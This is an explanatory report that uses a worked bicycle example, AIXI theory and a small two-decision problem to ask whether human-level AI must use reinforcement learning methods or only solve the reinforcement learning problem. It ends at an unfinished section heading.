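# The problem of intelligence and the methods for solving it: must human-level AI use reinforcement learning?

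## The question and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that deals with learning from reward. An agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, takes actions, observes the results, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Researchers have long argued about how central this idea is to intelligence, and in particular about whether an AI that matched people across most intellectual tasks would have to use it.

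David Silver gave a careful answer in an interview of 3 April 2020, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Silver* (2020). Silver had led the work on AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional player at the board game Go. He told the host, Lex Fridman, that after five years of programming video games he took a year out to read, found the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, and went to Alberta to write a doctorate on computer Go under Sutton. Reinforcement learning appealed to him as a way to put the goals of AI into "a single clear problem definition". Fridman suggested that reinforcement learning is therefore at the core of intelligence and would be at the core of any human-level system.

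Silver did not quite agree. "I think it's helpful to separate out the problem from the solution," he replied. Here is his answer in steps.

1. The problem of intelligence can be formalised as the reinforcement learning problem. Silver hedged here: he claimed that the formalisation captures "most, if not all" of what people mean by intelligence. The section *Can intelligence be stated as maximising reward?* tests this claim, together with the bolder version that Silver later defended in the paper *Reward is enough*.
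2. So a human-level AI, if we ever have one, would be a solution to the reinforcement learning problem. This depends on what counts as a solution, which is a matter for *Stating a problem without choosing a method*.
3. A problem does not fix the method that solves it. Silver left this unsaid, but his answer needs it. *Different methods for the same reinforcement learning problem* puts it to the test.
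4. So whether reinforcement learning methods must appear in a human-level AI is a further question, on which "we should keep an open mind". *Must a human-level system use reinforcement learning? Arguments from principle* takes up the theoretical case, and the sections after it bring in the evidence from trained networks, from brains and from current AI systems.

"Solution" has to be used loosely in this argument. People do not maximise anything perfectly, so a human-level system would be a good solution but not an optimal one. The argument also has a small gap. If the formalisation captures only most of intelligence, as the hedge allows, a human-level AI would have to solve the reinforcement learning problem and do something else as well. This does little harm to Silver's conclusion, which hardly depends on the formalisation. Someone who thinks that reward is a hopeless way to describe intelligence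 can still ask whether engineers will need reinforcement learning methods to build it. The formalisation helps explain why reinforcement learning can seem inevitable, because if Silver is right, it is inevitable as a description of the task.

Later in the same interview, Silver said he felt that reinforcement learning was the only thing that could ultimately work, a remark that belongs with the arguments from principle. He has since left Google DeepMind to lead Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up that aims to reach superintelligence by reinforcement learning (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). This is consistent with his 2020 answer, because a researcher can commit to one method and still hold that the statement of the problem doesn't require it.

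Neither man defined "human-level" in this exchange, and authors define it differently. Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, thinks of artificial general intelligence as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. A looser standard requires only that the system match people across most intellectual tasks. The choice matters for the argument because a system could meet the looser standard and still be unable to learn to ride a bicycle.

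### A child learns to cycle

A child riding a bicycle for the first time illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The child is the *agent*, and the *environment* is whatever the child's choices act on, including the bicycle, the road and the wind. At each moment the child takes in an *observation* (the tilt of the frame, the speed, the approaching kerb) and picks an *action* (turn the handlebars a little, push a pedal, brake). The environment then changes, and the child takes in a new observation.

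The same action can have different results. A turn of the handlebars that keeps a rider upright on a dry road may cause a fall on gravel. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, gives a toy example in which an agent takes action 2 in situation 65 twice. The first time, it earns 7 units and moves to situation 15; the second time, it earns 5 and moves to situation 44.

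Those units are the *reward*, the number that the agent receives at each step. For the child, each second upright might count as +1 and a fall as −10. Engineers who build self-riding bicycles have to specify such numbers. In *CycleRL* (2026), the controller of an autonomous bicycle receives a constant reward for every time step the bicycle keeps going, a further reward for holding the target speed, and a penalty for control effort. A training run ends after 64 seconds, or sooner if the bicycle leans past 45 degrees.

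Nobody gives a child numerical rewards. If the description fits children at all, the reward must come from somewhere in the child's own brain. The boundary between agent and environment is then inside the head, not at the skin, because the agent is only the part that chooses, and the part that produces the reward belongs to its environment. *What animals and people show* covers the evidence on whether brains work this way.

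The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Suppose each second upright earns a reward of 1, and each second of delay cuts a reward's value by a tenth. A child who stays up for three seconds before falling collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, before any penalty for the fall. A child who never fell would approach a total of 10. The agent is supposed to maximise the return, and seeking only the next reward can be a poor way to do that. Pedalling harder is frightening now, but a faster bicycle is easier to balance a few seconds later.

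The terms so far describe the child's task, and the next four describe what might go on inside someone who is good at it. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action given what the agent has observed. "Steer towards the side you are falling to" is a decent policy. A *value function* estimates the return to expect from a situation or an action. The child's feeling, at a certain angle of lean, that the ride is about to end is a crude value function. A *world model* predicts what will happen next, including the effects of actions. A child who knows, without having tried it, that grabbing the front brake will pitch the bicycle forward has a world model. *Planning* means using a model to work out good actions without trying them in the world, as the child does when picking a way round a puddle ahead.

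On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Silver called the value function, the policy and the model the most common building blocks of solution methods. The familiar branches of reinforcement learning come from designers' choices about which of these to represent explicitly. His distinction between the problem and its solution methods therefore also divides the vocabulary. Stating the problem requires an agent, an environment, observations, actions, rewards and a rule for adding up the rewards, but not a value function.

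A learner can also improve without any reward. In *supervised learning*, it receives examples with the right answer attached, as when a child on a bicycle copies a parent's calls of "left, left, now right". Kaelbling and colleagues distinguish this from reinforcement learning, in which the learner finds out the immediate reward and the next situation after each action, but never which action would have been best in the long run. *Pretraining* means training a network to predict a large body of recorded data, such as text, before any further training. It is roughly like a child watching others ride for a year, until the child can predict what a wobbling bicycle will do next, and only then trying to ride.

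Real children have to practise riding to learn to cycle, and the type of bicycle they practise on matters. *Learning to Cycle*, a study of 50 children with an average age just under six, gave one group six sessions on balance bicycles, which have no pedals, and another group six sessions on bicycles with training wheels. Both groups then had four sessions on ordinary bicycles. Every child in the balance-bicycle group learned to set off, ride and brake unaided, compared with 77% of the training-wheel group. The success rates alone do not explain the difference. One guess, based on reinforcement learning, is that children learn less about balance with training wheels because the wheels stop the bicycle from tipping, so a child who leans badly faces no consequence to learn from.

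### One name, three things

Sutton and Barto write in their textbook that "reinforcement learning" refers to a problem, a class of methods that work well on it, and the field that studies both. They attribute many confusions to failing to distinguish the problem from the methods.

Whether a statement about reinforcement learning is true can depend on which of these meanings the speaker has in mind. For example, an engineer might calculate a steering rule from a bicycle's equations of motion, install it in a self-riding bicycle and never change it. If "reinforcement learning" means the problem, the bicycle counts, because it has to choose actions over time and we can score it for every second it stays upright. If the name means a procedure that improves behaviour by trying actions and using the rewards that follow, the bicycle doesn't count, because its rule never improved through trial. If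 the name means the field, the bicycle may still count. In a set of answers to common questions, Sutton calls the name "dated" because much of the field does not concern learning and only works out plans from complete knowledge of the environment, as the engineer did.

Others have solved the bicycle problem by trial and error. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) describes how Randløv and Alstrøm used reinforcement learning in 1998 to keep a simulated bicycle upright and steer it to a target 1,000 metres from its starting point. In *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning*, Fahmi, Ilvonen and colleagues (2026) taught a bicycle robot to do wheelies, bunny hops and front flips, and tested the approach in simulation and on the physical robot. Both projects are reinforcement learning in either sense of the term. The engineer who uses equations can still be working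 on the same problem as these researchers.

Fridman suggested that reinforcement learning would be at the core of any human-level system. If he meant the reinforcement learning problem, the suggestion is true if Silver is right about the formalisation. If he meant methods that try actions and learn from the rewards, it is a substantial claim that might well be false. But Sutton and Barto count *any* method well suited to the problem as a reinforcement learning method. On that usage the suggestion is true almost by definition, so it doesn't help an engineer decide what to build, and it settles Silver's open question without any evidence. Fridman's next remark in the interview drifted towards this usage. He granted that other approaches might replace today's specific ones, and added that they could still fall under "the very large umbrella of RL".

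The term can be used even more broadly. *reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, applies it to every kind of training in which the algorithm receives its objective as numerical rewards, with supervised learning as an important special case. The post cites Barto, who wrote that any supervised learning task can be converted into a reinforcement learning task. By this usage, a network trained only to predict text is a product of reinforcement learning. The post concedes that this category is much broader than what people normally mean, though the reason for wanting a term for it is sensible. Two people who agree on every fact about language models could still disagree about whether those models vindicate reinforcement learning, because they use the term differently.

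The question remains open under the narrow usage, so this report distinguishes the problem from the methods. The *reinforcement learning problem* is to choose actions over time so as to maximise total reward, in an environment that returns observations and rewards. A *reinforcement learning method* is a procedure that improves behaviour by trying actions and using the rewards that follow.

### The problem does not require learning

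The definition just given does not mention learning, even though the problem is called reinforcement learning. Silver made this point a few minutes after his answer to Fridman, saying that the problem "doesn't actually stipulate that you have to learn". An agent could try to maximise its rewards without learning anything, but he thought it would do so poorly in any sufficiently large and complex environment, where learning is the only way to perform well. On this view, learning is the first step of the solution, and the reason for it is practical. An engineer can work out in advance how to steer a bicycle on a flat road, but not how to handle everything in a child's life.

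Other authors include learning in the definition of the problem. Kaelbling and colleagues agree with Silver that reinforcement learning is a class of problems and not a set of techniques, but they define it as the problem of an agent that "must learn behavior through trial-and-error interactions" with its environment. In the textbook section *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, the agent also has to learn, because it knows at the start which situations and actions are possible but not how the world responds to an action or what earns reward.

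The choice of definition matters because Silver's argument works only with his own. If the problem is defined to include trial and error, the engineer's bicycle no longer solves it, however well it rides, and perhaps neither would a human-level AI whose designers had given it all its abilities in some other way. One could then no longer say that a human-level AI would solve the reinforcement learning problem whatever methods were used to build it, because the problem itself would specify part of the method.

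Researchers also disagree about when learning may stop. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* describes the standard view, in which an agent looks for a policy that maximises long-term reward, so that learning amounts to finding a solution. The paper contrasts this with the case in which the best agents never stop learning. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think the second case describes the real world. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises their "big world hypothesis" as the claim that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. They have a stake in this view because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

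If they are right, Silver's "sufficiently large and complex" environment is the one we live in, and a human-level AI will have to learn as it goes. That is a good argument for learning, but not yet for reinforcement learning methods, because an agent can keep correcting its predictions of what it will see next without using a reward.

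## Stating a problem without choosing a method

A programmer asked to "put this list in order" is given a goal but can choose how to achieve it. Computer scientists call this kind of instruction a *specification*, a condition that the result must meet. For sorting, the output must contain exactly the same items as the input, and no item may be larger than the one after it. Anyone can check this without looking inside the program.

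Many algorithms meet this specification. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among the earlier ones. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results. For a million items in random order, insertion sort makes about 250 billion comparisons and merge sort fewer than 20 million. A program that shuffles the list repeatedly until it happens to be in order also meets the specification, but it would take impractically long. A customer who needs a faster program may add a limit of 25 million comparisons. The limit rules out insertion sort and repeated shuffling, but it still doesn't specify which algorithm to use.

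The neuroscientist David Marr made a similar distinction for brains in his book *Vision* (1982). He thought that understanding any information-processing device requires describing it at three levels: what it computes and why, which representation and algorithm it uses, and what hardware carries them out. His example was a supermarket cash register, which adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing, returning an item cancels its price, and the total doesn't change if the goods are reordered or split into two piles. Marr pointed out that these rules define addition. The algorithm might add decimal digits and carry the tens, and a child with a pencil could follow the same algorithm on very different hardware.

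In these terms, Silver's claim about intelligence belongs to the top level, and reinforcement learning methods belong to the middle one. A top-level account covers what function is computed and why, and *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* (2022) argues that the "why" has to explain what makes the function appropriate for the task. For reward maximisation, this means asking whether it captures intelligence, which a separate section discusses.

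Marr thought the levels were linked, but only loosely. Multiplication is much easier with Arabic numerals than with Roman ones, and an algorithm that works well in a brain may work badly on a digital computer. So even when a problem can in principle be solved by many methods, few of them may work on the available hardware.

### The problem in symbols

The usual formal statement of the reinforcement learning problem is the *Markov decision process*. It has five parts:

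- a set of states, S
- a set of actions, A
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′
- the expected reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s
- a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The task is to find a policy π that maximizes the expected return, where the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … and "expected" means averaged over the possible random outcomes. In the example of the child on the bicycle, γ was 0.9.

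"Markov" refers to the assumption that the state holds all the information that matters for predicting the next reward and the next state (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*). A bicycle's angle of lean isn't enough, because a bicycle leaning at five degrees may be falling or recovering. Adding the rate of lean and the forward speed makes the assumption reasonable. The assumption is also very useful mathematically, because every Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that is fixed and involves no randomness, and dynamic programming can calculate such a policy from P and R without any trials.

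Real agents seldom observe a state this complete. A more general formulation drops states and uses the whole history, meaning every action, observation and reward so far. A policy π gives the probability of each action after a given history. An environment μ gives the probability of each next observation and reward, after a given history and action. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define the return from time t, with rewards between 0 and 1, as

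Rₜ = (1 − γ)(rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …)

The factor 1 − γ keeps the return between 0 and 1 as well. A policy's value is its expected return given the history. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, contrast this setting, which assumes as little as possible about the environment, with the Markov decision processes that many leading algorithms assume.

The definition does not depend on how π arrives at its probabilities. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) remark that π could even be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard.

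The problem is harder when the agent doesn't know its environment. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) calls this the general reinforcement learning problem, which is to construct an agent that collects as much reward as possible, over time, from an unknown environment. Silver co-authored the paper, so he had worked with this formal statement about a decade before the interview. To make "unknown" precise enough to judge an agent, we need to specify which environments it might face and how much each one counts.

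Legg and Hutter supplied both in their measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

Here Υ (Greek capital upsilon) is the score of the agent π. The sum runs over every environment μ whose probabilities a program could compute and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts eight times as much as one that takes 13.

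The weights in Υ favor agents that usually bet on the simpler pattern. In Legg and Hutter's example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial also fits the four numbers and continues with 58. The chess computer Deep Blue would score badly because it earns a high reward in one rather complex environment and little elsewhere. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude learner, which keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action, would score higher.

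### An optimal agent that nobody can build

The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000. It combines prediction with look-ahead. Veness and colleagues give a formula for the action it takes at time t, which in slightly simplified notation is:

aₜ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x₁ … xₜ₊ₘ | a₁ … aₜ₊ₘ)

Each x is an observation together with its reward, and m is the number of steps that AIXI looks ahead. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the probabilities that the computable environments give to the whole sequence, past and imagined future, each multiplied by that environment's weight. An environment contributes little if it gave the actual past a low probability, and this is how AIXI learns. The square bracket adds up the rewards along the imagined future. The alternating sums average over what the environment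 might do, and the maxima select AIXI's best action at each later step. "Arg max" picks the first action of the best plan.

The playground slide example in Legg and Hutter's paper shows why looking ahead matters. In cycle k, resting at the bottom earns 2^(−k−4), climbing earns nothing, and sliding down earns 2^(−k). An agent that considers only the next reward rests forever. Over the first two cycles, resting twice earns 3/64, while climbing and then sliding earns 16/64, so an agent that looks two steps ahead climbs.

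*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal on average, meaning that no other agent has a higher expected reward over all computable environments with the weights above. Other agents can still collect more reward in particular environments. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. The look-ahead alone also grows too fast to be practical. With four actions and ten possible percepts, a search ten steps deep has 40¹⁰ branches, about ten million billion. Veness and colleagues therefore treat AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour, not as an algorithm.

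AIXI only reweights its hypotheses about the environment and plans afresh at every step. It uses none of the updates that people usually associate with reinforcement learning, such as temporal-difference learning, which corrects an estimate of future reward when a slightly later estimate differs from it, or policy-gradient methods, which shift a policy towards actions that turned out well. An agent can therefore be optimal for the reinforcement learning problem, by a formal standard from within the field, without using the field's best-known methods. This is good evidence for the unstated step in Silver's answer, that a problem doesn't determine the method that solves it.

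AIXI predicts rewards, among other things, and can use past rewards to choose better actions, so it arguably counts as a reinforcement learning method even under the narrow definition. AIXI shows that the choice of algorithm is open, but not that an agent in an unknown environment could ignore its rewards, which are its most direct evidence of what earns reward.

Leike and Hutter (2015) give a stranger solution in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, a table of AIXI's actions for the first k steps, followed by any fixed action. They prove that its score comes as close to AIXI's as we like if k is large enough, because discounting makes the later rewards negligible. The table never updates anything. Like the program that shuffles a list until it is in order, it meets the specification but is useless in practice. With ten possible percepts per step, covering 80 steps takes about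 10⁸⁰ entries, and nobody could work out what to write in them.

### Three ways towards the same ideal

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, a practical version of AIXI. It keeps AIXI's basic design, in which the agent learns a model and then searches it, but approximates each half separately. For prediction it uses context tree weighting, which forecasts the next symbol by mixing many simple models that use different lengths of recent history. For look-ahead it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures from the model, extends the search where the results look promising and averages the rewards it finds. They reported encouraging results on a range of problems involving chance and hidden information.

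Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues removed AIXI's search in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. Their 2023 agent, Self-AIXI, keeps a weighted mixture of environments and adds a weighted mixture of policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions. It estimates the return from taking each available action and then behaving as predicted, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The choice improves a little on the predicted behaviour, and the mixture of policies learns from it, so the next prediction starts from a better policy. Catt and colleagues liken this to the simplest temporal-difference agents, so Self-AIXI has something similar to the updates that AIXI lacks. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that Self-AIXI resembles human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually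 follow. Self-AIXI is still an ideal agent that nobody could run in its full form.

Catt and colleagues claimed to prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. Kim and Lee, following a criticism by Cole Wyeth, say the proof of Self-AIXI's optimality rested on unjustified assumptions. They repair the result by making Self-AIXI occasionally act at random. The repaired agent eventually comes within a small margin of optimal if its hypotheses include the true environment and its own policy.

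Kim and Lee also remove the model of the environment. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the return of each action directly from the history and takes the action with the highest predicted return, apart from occasional random choices. They describe it as the first agent without a world model that provably comes close to optimal in this general setting. Their proof similarly requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the true pattern of returns that its own behaviour produces. A world model is therefore part of the method and is not essential to every ideal agent.

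### Optimal according to which weights?

K(μ) depends on the reference computer, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. This matters little when measuring the complexity of a string, because changing the computer alters the result by at most a fixed number of bits. Leike and Hutter show that the effect on AIXI is not limited in this way.

Leike and Hutter's main example is the *dogmatic prior*, where a prior is the set of weights an agent initially gives to possible environments. For any computable policy, however poor, they construct a prior that puts about 99% of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy. After the first deviation, this environment gives zero reward forever, which they call hell. Deviating therefore has an expected value below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and AIXI conforms as long as the policy's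 expected value is higher than that. Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because while AIXI conforms, the hell environment makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture and its weight never falls. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI does the same, which is worse than random guessing.

The prior is part of both the problem and the agent. It sets how much each environment counts in Υ and the probability AIXI initially assigns to each environment. AIXI gets the top score by construction when the two priors match, but can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when they differ. Some choices of reference computer make "do nothing" a nearly optimal policy.

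Leike and Hutter regard the machines behind their examples as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard but repeats the warning that a bad prior can stop AIXI from ever acting optimally. Silver's separation of the problem from the method still holds, since someone can choose the prior's weights without choosing an algorithm. But the general reinforcement learning problem is a family of problems, and an agent that excels at one may fail at another.

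### What belongs to the problem?

In practical work, the problem is even harder to separate from the method. One way to tell whether something is part of the problem is to ask whether it would change the score of a finished agent that nobody is allowed to look inside.

The discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count, can be part of the problem or part of the method. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in each cycle. After 100 cycles the totals are 90 and 36, but after 1,000 they are 900 and 936, so which agent is better depends on how much we care about later rewards. Legg and Hutter did not want a free parameter in a definition of intelligence, so they capped each environment's total reward instead, which builds the preference about time into the rewards. Engineers also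 adjust the discount factor to improve training. They may train a game-playing agent with γ = 0.99 because that makes learning more stable, and then report its undiscounted score. That γ is part of the method, even though it looks the same as one that defines the problem.

An *exploration bonus* is an extra reward for trying unfamiliar things. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) mentions one version, in which the agent earns reward for improving its model of how the environment changes. The bonus is part of the method if we still judge the agent by the original reward, but if we want an agent that seeks knowledge for its own sake, the bonus becomes the reward and defines a different problem.

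Whether an agent needs extra exploration depends on the standard we hold it to. An agent that maximises expected reward under its prior already gathers information whenever it expects doing so to increase its reward. With a dogmatic prior, this can be far too little exploration. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that explores more and, on average over time, approaches the best achievable value in every computable environment, whatever the reference computer. To do this, it must take actions that, by its own estimate, will probably lose it a lot of reward or be dangerous. I'd hesitate to call either standard right for a child riding a bicycle near a busy road.

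The requirement that an agent never stop learning is a harder case. On the standard view, learning ends when the agent finds a solution. Abel and colleagues trace this view partly to the Markov decision process, which always has a fixed optimal policy to find, and they prefer to treat learning as adaptation. But the contrast between a fixed policy and a learning agent fades when policies depend on whole histories instead of states, because an agent that learns all its life is then a single function π that maps ever longer histories to actions. If the environment keeps changing, the best π will keep responding to recent events, so the problem doesn't need a separate requirement to keep learning.

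Kim and Lee note that the theory is so tidy because it assumes a perfect learner. It therefore sets aside practical problems such as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Abel and colleagues also ask how to evaluate agents when no optimal solution can be found. That difficulty does not undermine Silver's argument, which requires only a good solution.

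A problem is hardest to separate from the method for solving it when computation is limited. A score based on behaviour alone can't distinguish AIXI from the giant table that copies it. But if the problem requires a program to run on a particular computer in real time, one program can qualify while another with identical behaviour doesn't, so we have to measure the program as well as its actions. Abel and colleagues observe that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent, and that a particular algorithm such as Q-learning can't serve as one. Without such a model, it is hard to state in general terms what an agent with limited computation should achieve.

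A limit on computation doesn't specify a method, but it can leave very few that work. Several methods can sort a million items within 25 million comparisons, but no method that works by comparison can always do so within 18 million. Any human-level AI will run on a finite computer, so its designers will face such a limit. That limit may narrow the choice of method even though the definition of the problem leaves it open. Whether reinforcement learning methods are the only ones that fit within the limit depends on what each method can do and how much computation it needs.

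## Different methods for the same reinforcement learning problem

A problem with two decisions is small enough to solve by hand in several ways. An agent starts in state A, where it can *take* a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or *wait*, which gives no reward and leads to state B. In B it can play *safe*, which gives a reward of 2, or *gamble*, which gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. Either choice ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward in B is worth 0.9 times as much from A.

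Taking gives a return of 1. Waiting and playing safe gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Waiting and gambling gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 5 = 1.35 on average, though any single gamble returns either 4.5 or 0. The best policy is therefore to wait and then play safe. Seven methods can find this policy, and they differ in what information they require beforehand and whether they learn from rewards.

### Calculating the answer from a known model

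*Dynamic programming* works backwards from the end of the problem. It needs a complete model, which here means the payoffs, the probability of 0.3 and the fact that waiting leads to B. With that model, it can calculate the best choices without running any episodes. In B, playing safe is worth 2 and gambling is worth 1.5 on average, so B is worth 2 to an agent that chooses well. Waiting in A is then worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is more than the 1 from taking.

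In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton writes that dynamic programming "is not a learning method", because it computes the best behaviour from a model supplied in advance. But it produces a value function, as do the best-known trial-and-error methods.

### Learning values by trial and error

One of these methods is *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent has no model. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and after every step it corrects the estimate:

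Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. If the episode has ended, the maximum is set to zero. The square bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, and the step size α sets how much of that gap the update closes.

Suppose that every estimate starts at zero, α is 0.5, and the agent waits and plays safe three times.

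| Episode | Q(A, wait) | Q(B, safe) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.75 |

In the first episode, waiting earns nothing and leads to a state whose estimated value is still zero, so the estimate for waiting stays at zero. Playing safe earns 2, and its estimate rises halfway there, to 1. In the second episode, waiting leads to a state with an estimate of 1, which is worth 0.9 from A, so the estimate for waiting rises halfway to that, to 0.45. The reward affects estimates one step further back with each episode. With more episodes, the estimates for waiting and playing safe approach 1.8 and 2.

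The agent could also get stuck. If it chooses take first, Q(A, take) rises to 0.5 while Q(A, wait) is still zero. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate will then keep choosing take and never reach B. Sutton, Barto and Williams, in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, recommend occasionally choosing a random action. They cite a proof by Watkins that the estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof also requires the step size α to shrink at a suitable rate. If α stays at 0.5, a single win raises Q(B, gamble) to at least 2.5, which is more than playing safe is worth, so the agent will keep returning to gambling after a win.

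Q-learning and dynamic programming use much the same arithmetic, and differ mainly in whether the rewards come from the world or from a model. Sutton's Dyna agents learn a model from their own experience and apply the same update both to real steps and to imaginary steps that they generate from the model. In his test maze of 6 by 9 squares, an agent that added 100 imaginary steps to each real one had generally found the shortest route by its fourth trip. In the two-decision problem, one real episode of waiting and playing safe would be enough for a Dyna agent to bring Q(A, wait) close to 1.8, because it could replay both steps repeatedly.

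Someone without a model could also run trials, estimate the model from the results (the gamble seems to pay about three times in ten) and then use dynamic programming. Sutton and colleagues call this an indirect method. Its drawback is the amount of computation, since the agent has to recompute its plan whenever the model changes. They find Q-learning attractive mainly because it needs far less computation at each step.

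### Improving the policy without estimating values

A *policy gradient* method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Suppose the agent starts by tossing a coin in each state. Its average return is then about 1.29. After each episode, it changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, by the rule

θ ← θ + η G Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where G is the episode's return and η is a small step size. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to change θ so that the action it chose at time t becomes more probable. In words, the agent makes everything it just did more likely, in proportion to how well the episode went.

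A winning gamble has a return of 4.5, so it gives gambling a bigger push than playing safe ever gets. But only three in ten gambles win, and a losing gamble gives no push. The losses bring the average push for gambling down to 1.35, below the 1.8 for playing safe, so over many episodes the policy drifts towards playing safe.

*Evolutionary methods* search over whole policies. They run a number of policies, score each by its total return, keep the best and change them at random to produce the next generation. With only three policies to compare, we can run each many times and keep the one with the highest average. A few runs would not be enough. The gambler has a higher average than the safe player 30% of the time after one run each, about 15% of the time after ten runs each, and about 1% of the time after a hundred.

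An evolutionary method does not use information about which states a policy passed through or which action earned the reward. This information matters little when there are only two decisions. It matters more in a problem with 20 states and two actions in each, which has about a million policies but only 40 action values. Evolutionary methods can still be competitive on much larger problems, as the results in *What current AI systems show* demonstrate.

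### Asking for a return

In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer. Barto and Thomas Dietterich considered in 2004 whether a reinforcement learning problem could be turned completely into a supervised one and concluded: "In general, there is no way to do this." *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) quotes this remark and then describes a way around it. The agent learns to obey commands such as "obtain this much reward in this much time". The method is called "upside-down" because its network takes a desired return and outputs an action, whereas a value function takes an action and predicts the return.

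*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) applied a similar idea with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to test whether this approach could replace conventional reinforcement learning algorithms. The network trains on recorded episodes. At each step it receives the situation and the total reward that followed, and it learns to predict the action that the recorded agent chose. After training, a user enters a desired total reward, and the agent takes the action the network predicts. The agent subtracts each reward it receives from the desired total.

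To try this on the two-decision problem, suppose someone records 400 episodes of an agent that chooses by coin toss in each state, and the outcomes occur in exactly their expected proportions.

| Actions | Episodes | Return |
|---|---|---|
| take | 200 | 1 |
| wait, safe | 100 | 1.8 |
| wait, gamble and win | 30 | 4.5 |
| wait, gamble and lose | 70 | 0 |

If the user asks for a return of 1.8, the agent earns it every time. All 100 episodes with that return contain the same two actions, wait and then safe, so the network predicts those actions.

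Requesting a higher return makes the agent worse. The highest recorded return is 4.5, and all 30 episodes with that return consist of waiting and then gambling. If the user requests 4.5, the agent therefore follows the gambler's policy, waiting in A and gambling in B every time, and its average return is 1.35. This mistake is easy to make because upside-down agents are normally run with the request set to the maximum reward, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains.

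Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give a formula for the policy that such a network learns from unlimited data:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here g is the requested return and β is the policy that produced the data. In B, the requested return rises from 4.5 to 5 because the discount no longer applies. The probability of gambling is then 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.15 = 1. If the gamble paid off only once in a million attempts, 0.3 and 0.15 would shrink by the same factor and the probability would still be 1. Only gambling can produce a 5, so an agent that copies the episodes that ended in 5 will gamble however poor the odds.

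This happens because the network learns how likely an agent is to have gambled, given that it won 5, whereas a good decision depends on how likely an agent is to win 5, given that it gambles. The 70 losing gambles would supply this information, but a request for 4.5 filters them out, and gambling never fails in the episodes that remain. The agent can therefore copy the winners' actions without getting their result, which depended on chance. Without chance outcomes, this problem wouldn't arise, because the actions that once led to a return would always lead to it again.

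### Does a better request solve the problem?

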